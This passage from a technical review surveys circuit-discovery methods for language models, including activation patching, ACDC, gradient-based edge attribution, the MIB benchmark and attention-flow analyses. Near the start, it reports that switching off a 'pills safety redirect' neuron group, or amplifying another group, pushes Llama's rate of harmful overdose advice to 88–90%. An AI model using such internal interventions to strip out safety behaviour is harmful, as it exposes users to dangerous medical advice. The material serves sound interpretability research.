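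They then ran the complete system on a set of questions about state capitals. With nothing switched off, Llama gave Austin a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". The effects therefore matched the labels fairly well, even though the system had formed and labelled the groups without human help.

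A harder test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of attempts. Switching off a group of 13 neurons, labelled "pills safety redirect", raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activity of another group that responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%.

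The experiments used MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features, though the grouping and labelling steps can work with either. The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand, 64 for the capitals and 20 for the pills. With 64 groups, a standard measure of how clearly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.19, so many nodes fit a neighbouring group almost as well as their own.

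## Component graphs whose edges are tested by intervention

When building a component graph, researchers keep an edge between two attention heads or MLP blocks only if cutting it changes the model's behaviour. An attribution graph instead describes a substitute for the model, and researchers test it on the original only after drawing it.

There is a good case for testing edges by intervention, because a connection can have a large weight but little effect, like the one from "IN" to "utions" in Turner, Wu and Batson's small transformer. Cutting an edge measures its effect in the model itself. The graph has no error nodes, since no part of it comes from a trained substitute. It can also include the inputs that determine where a head attends, which attribution graphs usually freeze. Researchers can then test the finished circuit by disrupting all the other edges at once. If the circuit contains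 everything the task needs, the behaviour should not change. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) argues that this property, circuit faithfulness, is what justifies studying a circuit instead of the whole model. The drawback is that researchers have to find out separately what each head does, which Ameisen and colleagues gave as a reason for using features.

### The component graph of GPT-2 small

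Researchers developed most of these methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its component graph has one node for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, plus one for the embeddings and one for the output. A node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and an edge is one term in that sum. To cut the edge from u to v, researchers change u's term in the input to v but not in the inputs to other nodes.

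A head has separate inputs for its queries and keys, which decide where it attends, and its values, which it copies. Each layer contributes 13 nodes, so a head in the first layer has one source (the embeddings) and a head in the last has 1 + 11 × 13 = 144. Counting one head per layer, the 12 layers have 870 sources in total.

| Target | Number of edges |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values of the heads | 12 × 3 × 870 = 31,320 |
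| MLP blocks, which also read the heads in their own layer | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 |

This graph uses one node for each head across all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every position its own copy of each node, which raises the total to about 590,000 edges on short prompts. The same method produces a graph with over 25 million edges for Llama 3 8B.

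### Activation patching

The standard test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which gave the correct name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

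To find the parts responsible, researchers use activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the researchers store all its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads a version without the information the task needs. Hanna and colleagues, for example, change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves the model with no reason to prefer Mary to John. In the patched run, the model reads the clean prompt again, but one component or edge carries its value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. The effect of an edge, in the notation of Barez and colleagues, is

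effect = M(clean run) − M(patched run)

where M is the score. (Researchers can also restore a clean value in a corrupted run, which asks a different question.)

Zero ablation replaces a component's value with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a set of prompts. Resampling uses the component's value from another prompt, either one drawn at random or, as above, a counterfactual prompt designed by the researcher.

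Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation first and found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's usual average. They switched to mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head is passing on but preserves the information that it is passing on a name. Other researchers prefer resampling, objecting that even an average may be a value the model never produces.

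The example graph shows how much the choice can matter. With its numbers again read as effects, a is 4, b is 3, c is 5 and t is 5 on the clean input. If a is still 4 on the corrupted input but b falls to 1, then c is 3 and t is 3.4. The table gives the drop in t after replacing the value on one edge, with means taken over these two inputs.

| Edge | Zero | Mean | Corrupted value |
|---|---|---|---|
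| s→a | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| s→b | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| a→c | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| b→c | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| a→t | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| c→t | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Feature a contributes equally to the output on both inputs. Zero ablation measures that contribution, whereas substituting the corrupted values measures only effects that differ between the inputs.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's value only along chosen paths, a technique they named path patching. Three heads had a large positive effect on the score through their direct path to the logits. These "name mover" heads attend to the indirect object and copy it. To confirm the copying, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with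 less than 20% for an average head.

Next they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads had the largest effects, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to "John". These heads therefore normally steer attention away from the repeated name. One step further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including some that reliably lower the score of the right name and backups that take over when the name movers fail.

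The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when everything outside the circuit was replaced by averages. If the model works by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" to the prompt did raise the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, whereas an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. The circuit describes the main route well, but a stricter test showed that it leaves out something the model can use. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that separated the two by up to 3.09 logits, nearly the whole original logit difference.

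### Greedy edge removal

Wang and colleagues' search took a great deal of human judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm named ACDC. It starts from the full graph and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node, it tries the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace the edge's value with the one from the corrupted run, leaving all earlier removals in place.
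2. Measure how far the output probabilities now differ from the full model's, using a standard measure of the gap between two distributions (the KL divergence).
3. If the gap has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.

For the example graph, the measure is the drop in t and the threshold is 0.5. With corrupted values, ACDC keeps c→t, b→c and s→b, and deletes all three edges that touch a. Only the path s→b→c→t remains, so b and c are bottleneck nodes. With zeros, ACDC keeps all six edges and the graph has no bottleneck node.

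On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the right answer, and on the indirect-object task it recovered attention heads of this kind only with very small thresholds. More generally, its results varied with the threshold and the measure. The algorithm never reconsiders a deleted edge, so the order in which it tests edges can also affect the result.

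Researchers also have to check an edge-based circuit edge by edge. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node that the circuit uses as a source, which restores many connections the algorithm had deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of ACDC circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Testing each edge takes a separate run of the model, so a larger model costs more per run and needs more runs. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced as a way of finding circuits, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let z be the source node's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. Let L be the loss, here the negative of the score. For an edge from u to v,

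estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input in the clean run. This is a first-order Taylor estimate. It multiplies the change in activity by the slope at the starting point, as if the slope stayed the same all the way. In the example graph it does, so the estimate for b→c is (1 − 3) × (−0.8) = 1.6, which is exact.

Syed and colleagues compared their method with ACDC on three tasks, using circuits found by hand as the reference, and it did better on two. However, its scores were poor estimates of the effects of real patching, explaining only 27% of the variation across edges on the one task where they compared the two. They suggested using the estimates to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

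The estimate fails completely where the slope is zero. Suppose c in the example graph cannot exceed 4. On the clean input it receives 5 and stays at 4, so a small change in b has no effect and the estimate for b→c is 0. Real patching lowers c to 3 and reduces t by 0.8. Hanna and colleagues corrected this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each input matters. They blend the two prompts' embeddings to get several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, then average the slope over those points. With five points, their usual number, the slope in the example is −0.8 at two points and 0 at three, so the average is −0.32 and the estimate is 0.64. Using more points brings the estimate closer to 0.8.

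They tested both versions on six tasks with GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, the original version missed the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. It also chose so many disconnected heads that its circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty once disconnected parts were removed. The version with integrated gradients avoided this. On the indirect-object task, neither version was good enough when scored by logit difference. Their circuits levelled off at about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits from real patching soon recovered over 80%.

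### The MIB benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly judged new methods by their own tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark with four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1.

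To avoid depending on a single threshold, they calculate f for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the graph to all of it. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and it is higher when circuits include the components that help the model give the right answer. A second measure, the area between the curve and 1, is smaller when circuits match the model more closely, including the components that work against the right answer.

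Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition on the benchmark. These are some performance ratios for the indirect-object task, where higher is better:

| Method of scoring edges | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Gradient estimate, counterfactual values | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Gradient estimate, mean values | 0.29 | 0.71 |
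| Gradient estimate, optimal constants | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 |

Patching every edge involves no approximation, but it does not rank first, and on Qwen it ranks below integrated gradients. It measures each edge with all the others intact, whereas in a small circuit most of the others have been removed.

### Matryoshka attribution

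*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this problem by training the scores on circuits of every size. Each component or edge starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method draws a random budget k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Each component or edge then carries a mixture of its own value and its value on the counterfactual prompt, with a higher weight keeping more of its own value. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the mixed model still gives the clean answer. Components and edges with high scores keep their own values even under a small budget, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones. The method is closely related to integrated gradients, because after a single step of plain gradient descent the expected scores are a weighted version of integrated gradients.

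The method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and led on every combination of model and task. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They show which parts support the answer, but they exaggerate the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues point out that the measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. They propose an alternative, compactness, which counts how often a circuit still prefers the clean answer and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their method was sometimes ahead of integrated gradients and sometimes slightly behind. It moved ahead when they drew small budgets more often in training, but this lowered the performance ratio somewhat.

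### Ranking components without corrupted prompts

All these methods need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which someone has to design for each task. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) uses paraphrases instead. For each of 100 examples of a task, it averages the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights over five paraphrases, so that effects of wording tend to cancel. Within each layer's attention heads or MLP block, it then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients. A head ranks high if it has a large share in those directions and the gradients in its layer agree across examples.

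On GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues' method ranked heads and MLP weight matrices about as well as edge attribution patching and its variants. For the indirect-object task, its top ten heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as did those from integrated gradients. The method does not rank edges, so it does not produce a graph by itself. It makes the search easier to set up, but the evidence that it finds the right heads still comes from intervention, because Zhang and colleagues judged the rankings by patching with corrupted prompts.

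### Effects that depend on the replacement

The main objection to component graphs is that an edge has no single effect. In the example graph, a→c has an effect of 1.6 or 0 depending on the replacement. Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt swaps one name for a random one, the circuit explains how the model prefers the right name to a random name, but not how it produces the right name.

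Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reply that some replacements are better than others. They separate two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the prompt, which is what researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by producing a combination of signals it never met in training. Li and Janson call this "spoofing". Their solution is to replace the component with whatever constant does the least damage on average:

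a* = the constant a that minimises the expected loss when the component always outputs a

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than a*. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from particular constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage from zeros, means or random resampling must therefore be spoofing. In a linear graph such as the example graph, with squared error as the loss, a* is the mean. In a real model, researchers have to search for it by gradient descent.

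On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson measured the damage from replacing single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as means and 18% as much as random resampling. Most of the damage from those three methods was therefore a side effect of the replacement. The median ratio for counterfactual prompts was 89%, and the ranking of components was nearly the same as with the optimal constant. This supports the common preference for well-matched counterfactual prompts, and researchers can use the optimal constant for tasks where nobody can construct such prompts.

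Optimal constants show how well the model could do without a component, but not which components distinguish Mary from John, which a researcher may want to know instead. They also don't suit ACDC, which would have to find new constants for every candidate circuit because the best ones depend on which other edges are missing. The competition scores do not establish which replacement is best for finding circuits. Among the simple gradient estimates, counterfactual values did best on GPT-2 small and worst on Qwen, and the benchmark evaluated all the estimates using counterfactual values.

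## Flow networks and the choice of edge capacities

Patching measures the effect of changing one edge or a chosen set of edges. A flow network describes the whole graph, including how much could flow from input to output and where the bottleneck is. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a flow and a cut of the same size prove that the flow is the maximum and the cut is the minimum, as with the flow and cut of 5 in the example graph.

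The calculation also accounts for paths that share edges. The three paths in the example graph can carry 1, 2 and 3 separately, but they can't carry 6 together because two of them need the edge from c to t. In an ablation experiment, removing one of two parallel routes may change nothing if the other takes over. The flow calculation still counts both routes, because every cut has to include an edge from each.

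Attention weights are an obvious choice of capacity. They are never negative, one run of the model supplies all of them, and attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, give a better reason. They proved that if position t pays attention a to position s, a small change at s can alter the head's output at t by at most

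a × k × (size of the change)

where k depends on the head's matrices and on the vectors it is currently processing. To first order, then, an attention weight does limit what an edge can carry, and a weight of zero lets nothing through.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Above the first layer, each position already holds a mixture of several tokens, so a later layer's attention weights don't directly show which input tokens matter. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Both start by averaging the attention matrix W over the heads of a layer. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, they then add the identity matrix and halve the result, so that each row still sums to 1:

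A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Take two layers and three tokens, with each position reading only itself and earlier positions. In both layers, position 2 gives weight 0.4 to position 1 and 0.6 to itself, and position 3 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to positions 1, 2 and 3. Adding the residual connection produces this matrix:

| Reading position | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
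| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The model predicts the next token from position 3 after the second layer. Information from token 1 can reach that position by three routes. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 3 in the second, move to position 2 and then to position 3, or move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there.

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information passed along an edge. It multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes, which is the same as multiplying the two layers' matrices. Token 1 scores 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.205. Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity and computes the maximum flow from the token to the answer position. A route can carry only as much as its smallest weight, and here no two routes share an edge, so token 1 scores 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.35. In deeper graphs, routes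 share edges, so a maximum-flow algorithm has to divide the capacity of those edges among them.

| Token | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2325 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |

The two methods disagree about whether token 1 or token 2 matters more, although they use the same weights.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Every position in this model could attend to every other, unlike in the example. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They also computed the gradient of the output with respect to each token. The table gives the average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, between these measures and attention traced from the last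 layer.

| Compared with | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing tokens, verb model | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, a DistilBERT sentiment model | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

They judged flow the more reliable of the two, partly because it did better when traced from the middle layers. But the improvement over raw attention is smaller than the first row suggests, because raw attention from the first layer alone had a correlation of 0.69 with the effect of replacing tokens. None of the methods worked well on the sentiment model, which others had pretrained on ordinary text.

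### Too many routes from early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text. No position in a decoder can read later ones, so an early token has more routes to the answer than a late one. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) count 28 routes from the previous token in a 28-layer model and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

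They tested the prediction on 576 prompts with three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model. For 12 tokens in each prompt, they replaced the token with another of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, attention flow had an average correlation of 0.14 with the measured effects, compared with 0.32 for rollout.

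Jin and colleagues got much better results by using only one route per token. They treat the inverse of each weight as a resistance, add up the resistances along each route, and score a token by the route with the lowest total. In the three-token example, the lowest total is 11 for token 1 and about 7.9 for token 2, so token 2 ranks higher. This score had a correlation of 0.68 with the effects on the Wikipedia questions. Scoring a token by the smallest weight on its widest route worked nearly as well, which casts doubt on the idea that counting every path is an advantage. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the answers had only one, so these results may not hold for longer reasoning.

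*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a correction, which Jin and colleagues did not test. It divides each token's flow by a factor that makes all tokens score the same if all capacities are equal. This removes the advantage of having more routes, but it may also remove most of the useful information. In one of the Qwen3 models, a token's flow exactly equalled the sum of the last layer's weights from that token's position up to the answer. Dividing by the number of positions would give the average weight over those positions, which is a poor measure of the token itself.

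Counting indirect routes can also restore connections that a model has removed. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examines a model that estimates a person's pulse from video and keeps only the strongest attention connections in each layer. About 48% of the weight that rollout placed between different positions fell on pairs the model had masked out. These routes do exist, because two permitted steps can join positions that no single step joins. Rollout also predicted the model's behaviour about as well as raw attention did, but it would be misleading as a map of the model's attention.

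Attention flow is slow to compute as well. Jin and colleagues needed about 73 seconds to score every token of a Wikipedia prompt, compared with a tenth of a millisecond for rollout. *FlowPrune* prunes the flow network before computing the flow, to reduce this time.

### Capacities from gradients

A model can attend to a token without that token affecting its answer. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) therefore also use the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. They test three edge capacities, each averaged over heads: the attention weight, the gradient, and the product of the two. They set negative gradients and products to zero.

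They also deal with a weakness of maximum flow as a way of scoring tokens, which is that several different flows can have the same maximum value. The example graph has this problem. In the flow from the first section, s→a carries 3 and s→b carries 2, but they could just as well carry 2 and 3, with 1 unit on a→c and 3 on b→c. If a and b were tokens, either could come out ahead. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht choose a single flow by minimising

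−(total flow) − μ Σ [log f + log(u − f)]

where f is the amount on an edge, u is its capacity, the sum runs over all edges, and μ is a small positive number. Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, so the formula favours flows that stay away from both limits, and exactly one flow minimises it. For very small μ in the example graph, s→a carries about 2.62 and s→b about 2.38.

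Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff fairly by averaging what each player adds over every order of joining. The proof is correct, but the result is weaker than it seems. The proof uses a single flow and defines a group's payoff as the total its members carry in that flow, so each member's Shapley value is automatically the amount it carries. If we instead recompute the maximum flow for each group, a alone gives 3, b alone gives 3, and both together give 5. Each then adds 3 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. Metzger and colleagues made a similar point against an earlier Shapley claim. Two tokens can compete for capacity further along the network, so what one adds depends on whether the other is present.

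The tests used classifiers for reviews and news articles. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall means that the method's highest-scoring tokens mattered more to the prediction.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
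| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, product of both | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best method without flow | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

The product did best on every dataset except Yelp, an exception Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute to slang and typing errors. Its lead on Amazon and AG News is tiny. The three flow methods differ only in their capacities, and on IMDB changing the capacities moved the result from worse than rollout to far ahead of every other method. The gradients seem to account for most of the improvement.

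### Mutual information between neurons

Attention weights are not measured in units of information. Mutual information is. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = E[log₂ (p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)))]

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, assign an estimate of this quantity to every edge between neurons in neighbouring layers. To score an input, they multiply the values along each path from it to the output and add up the products, as rollout does.

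Multiplying bits along a path makes little sense. If an input shares 2 bits with a neuron, and the neuron shares 2 bits with the output, the method gives the path a value of 4. But when the neuron is the only link, the input and output can share at most 2 bits. A flow network stays within that limit by taking the smaller of the two numbers. Measuring neurons in pairs causes a different problem. If an output is 1 exactly when two random binary inputs differ, neither input alone shares any information with it. Both edges get a value of zero, although the two inputs together determine the output.

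The tests were small, and one of them contradicts the paper's conclusion. Davis and colleagues visualised and pruned networks for two simple datasets (iris flowers and banknotes), and accuracy fell only slightly at first. They also compared their scores for a digit classifier with a direct estimate of mutual information, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic measures the largest gap between two distributions, so 1.0 is the worst possible match. They report 1.0 for their method and 0.25 for integrated gradients, yet conclude that their method matches best.

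Other methods follow information about one chosen variable. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) sets out the problem of finding the path such information takes, for example how information about a tool's identity travels through the brain. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) applies this approach to bias in artificial networks, with membership of a protected group as the variable. The original definition only determines whether an edge carries such information. The later paper uses the trained weights to assign different amounts of information to a neuron's outgoing edges, so that researchers can choose which edges to change.

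### Curvature and bottleneck edges

Geometry offers a measure of bottlenecks that needs no flow calculation. Ollivier–Ricci curvature compares the length d of an edge with the cost W of moving a unit of mass from the neighbours of one end to the neighbours of the other by the cheapest routes:

κ = 1 − W / d

Suppose an edge of length 1 joins u and v, and each has two other neighbours, also at distance 1. We spread the mass evenly over the three neighbours of u, which include v, and move it to the three neighbours of v. One third moves one step from v to another of v's neighbours, and another third moves one step from a neighbour of u to u. The last third travels three steps, crossing the edge between u and v. W is therefore 5/3, and κ is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3. Shortcuts between the two neighbourhoods would lower W and raise the curvature, so negative values mark edges with few short detours around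 them.

*Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2026) adapts this measure to trained image classifiers. Each edge has length 1/|w|, where w is its trained weight, so that data travels easily along strong connections. The method spreads the mass over neighbouring neurons according to their activity on a given image. In networks with ReLU neurons, an edge has infinite length if the neuron at either end is off. Each weight's score is its lowest curvature over a small set of images, and the weights with the highest scores are pruned first.

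On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, this method could usually remove more weights before accuracy fell than four established pruning methods could. Its advantage was large on CIFAR-100, but on the simpler MNIST digits it did no better than removing the smallest weights. Reversing the order made accuracy collapse early, so the edges with negative curvature matter to the network. Ten images were enough to produce the ranking, but each took about 1,060 seconds of computing time, compared with a hundredth of a second for ranking weights by size.

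Ranking edges by curvature partly ranks them by weight size. With d = 1/|w|, the basic formula becomes κ = 1 − |w|W, so increasing a weight can only lower the curvature of its edge. This may be why ranking by size caught up with ranking by curvature when Tan and colleagues trained networks with strong weight decay, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Curvature is also a local measure. An edge can have strongly negative curvature even when hundreds of others connect the same two layers, so the pruning results show which edges matter, but not that the computation passes through a small cut.

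Earlier researchers used curvature on randomly wired networks, where routes differ more from one another. Glass, Spasov and Liò (2020), in *RicciNets*, used it to remove connections before training and cut computation by almost 35% without losing accuracy. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) uses chest X-rays to compare this curvature with a kind that takes less computation and with the number of shortest paths through each edge.

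### How the capacity rule places the bottleneck

A researcher could use the example graph's weights as capacities, either unchanged or rescaled so that the weights entering each node, or those leaving it, sum to 1. Another option is to set every capacity to 1.

| Capacity rule | Maximum flow | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as they are | 5 | a→t and c→t, at the output |
| Incoming weights sum to 1 | 1 | a→t and c→t, at the output |
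| Outgoing weights sum to 1 | 1 | s→a and s→b, at the input |
| Every capacity is 1 | 2 | four cuts tie, including both of the above |

Under the two normalised rules, the result does not depend on the weights. Raising the weight of c→t from 4 to 40 moves the minimum cut away from the output when the original weights are used as capacities, but normalising the incoming weights still gives a flow of 1 and a minimum cut at the output.

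This holds for any directed graph without cycles in which all weights are positive, every node except s has an incoming edge, and every node except t has an outgoing one. Extending any path as far as possible in both directions then gives a path from s to t. We normalise the weights of the edges into each node except s so that they sum to 1, and write w(u→v) for the new weight of an edge. With these weights as capacities, the edges into t form a cut of capacity 1, so no flow can exceed 1.

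To find a flow that reaches 1, walk backwards from t, choosing among the incoming edges at each node with probabilities equal to their weights. Let p(v) be the probability that the walk visits v, and send this amount along each edge:

f(u→v) = p(v) × w(u→v)

No edge carries more than its capacity, because p(v) is at most 1. The flow entering v is p(v), because the incoming weights sum to 1. The flow leaving v is the probability that the walk reaches v from some later node, which is also p(v) because a walk in a graph without cycles can reach v only once. The walk can stop only at s, so p(s) = 1 and the total flow is 1. The same argument works for outgoing weights with all the arrows reversed, and the cut of capacity 1 then consists of the edges leaving s.

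In the example graph, p is 0.52 for a, 0.48 for b and 0.80 for c. These values equal the nodes' influence in the pruning calculation, so influence is one of the maximum flows of the normalised graph.

The proof also covers attention graphs, where each row of weights sums to 1. If we connect all the input tokens to one source, the total flow to the answer is 1 for every prompt and every model. Flows from single tokens can still differ, but the cut at the answer limits them too. In the Qwen3 model mentioned above, that cut fully determined them.

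Leaving the weights unnormalised doesn't solve the problem, because their scale can be arbitrary. Suppose the numbers in the example graph are effects and c is a ReLU neuron. If we divide all the weights entering c by 10 and multiply the weight leaving it by 10, the network computes the same output. The effects on c shrink from 2 and 3 to 0.2 and 0.3, while its effect on t is still 4. The maximum flow drops from 5 to 1.5, and the minimum cut moves from the output to the edges a→c, b→c and a→t. Normalising the incoming effects would remove this dependence on scale, because each edge into c keeps the same share, but it would also fix the cut at the output. A claim about where a network has a bottleneck therefore needs a reason from outside the graph for its choice of capacities, and ideally an intervention that supports it (a later section examines the evidence for real bottlenecks).

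### Copied information

Flow conservation is harder to defend than any particular set of capacities, because a component's output is not divided among the components that read it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that any later component can read what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. If ten components read the same output, each receives all of it.

Copying doesn't create information. If capacities are in bits, all the information about the input that reaches the output still has to cross every cut, so the minimum cut remains a valid upper limit. Suppose every edge of the example graph can carry one bit, and s sends the same bit to a and b. The maximum flow is 2 bits, but only one bit of information can reach the output, so the limit is twice as high as it needs to be. Redundant networks will often produce this kind of overestimate.

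This reply doesn't justify attention flow, because attention weights don't measure information in bits. A head can give a position little weight and still copy a very large vector from it. Xu and colleagues proved that an input the model barely attends to can determine the output. When they extend their limit from one head to the whole network, they multiply along each path and add across paths, without dividing the amount at a position among the parts of the network that read from it. Their calculation therefore resembles rollout with an extra factor on each edge. It supports treating attention as a limit on a single edge, but not the conservation rule needed to turn such limits into a flow.

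### Effects that cancel

Edge capacities must be nonnegative, but a path can have a negative effect on an output. Suppose one path adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 4, for a net effect of 1. The maximum flow is 9 if we use absolute values as capacities, and 5 if we set negative values to zero, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht do. Attention weights can hide cancellation completely. Two heads with the same attention pattern but opposite output matrices together add nothing to the residual stream, yet their average attention weights are the same as if their output matrices were identical.

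Dai, Tan and Zhan (2017), in *Understanding the Feedforward Artificial Neural Network Model*, tried to keep the water analogy by treating neurons as containers and negative weights as pipes that drain them. A container that loses more than it receives passes nothing on, which is how a ReLU neuron behaves. But the drained water disappears, so flow is not conserved and the max-flow min-cut theorem doesn't apply.

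Using absolute values has the advantage of showing both paths, which a graph of only the net effect would hide. The negative path is important even though it nearly cancels the positive one, because cutting it raises the output from 1 to 5. But the total flow of 9 doesn't measure how strongly the input drives the output. A better solution is to give every node two copies, one for increases and one for decreases. A positive edge joins copies of the same kind, and a negative edge joins copies of opposite kinds, so suppressing a suppressor counts as promotion. The two paths then give a flow of 5 towards a higher output and 4 towards a lower one. The difference equals the net effect in this example, but not in general, because the smallest capacity on a path limits its flow, while the path's effect depends on the product of its weights.

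## How far the graph depends on the analyst's choices

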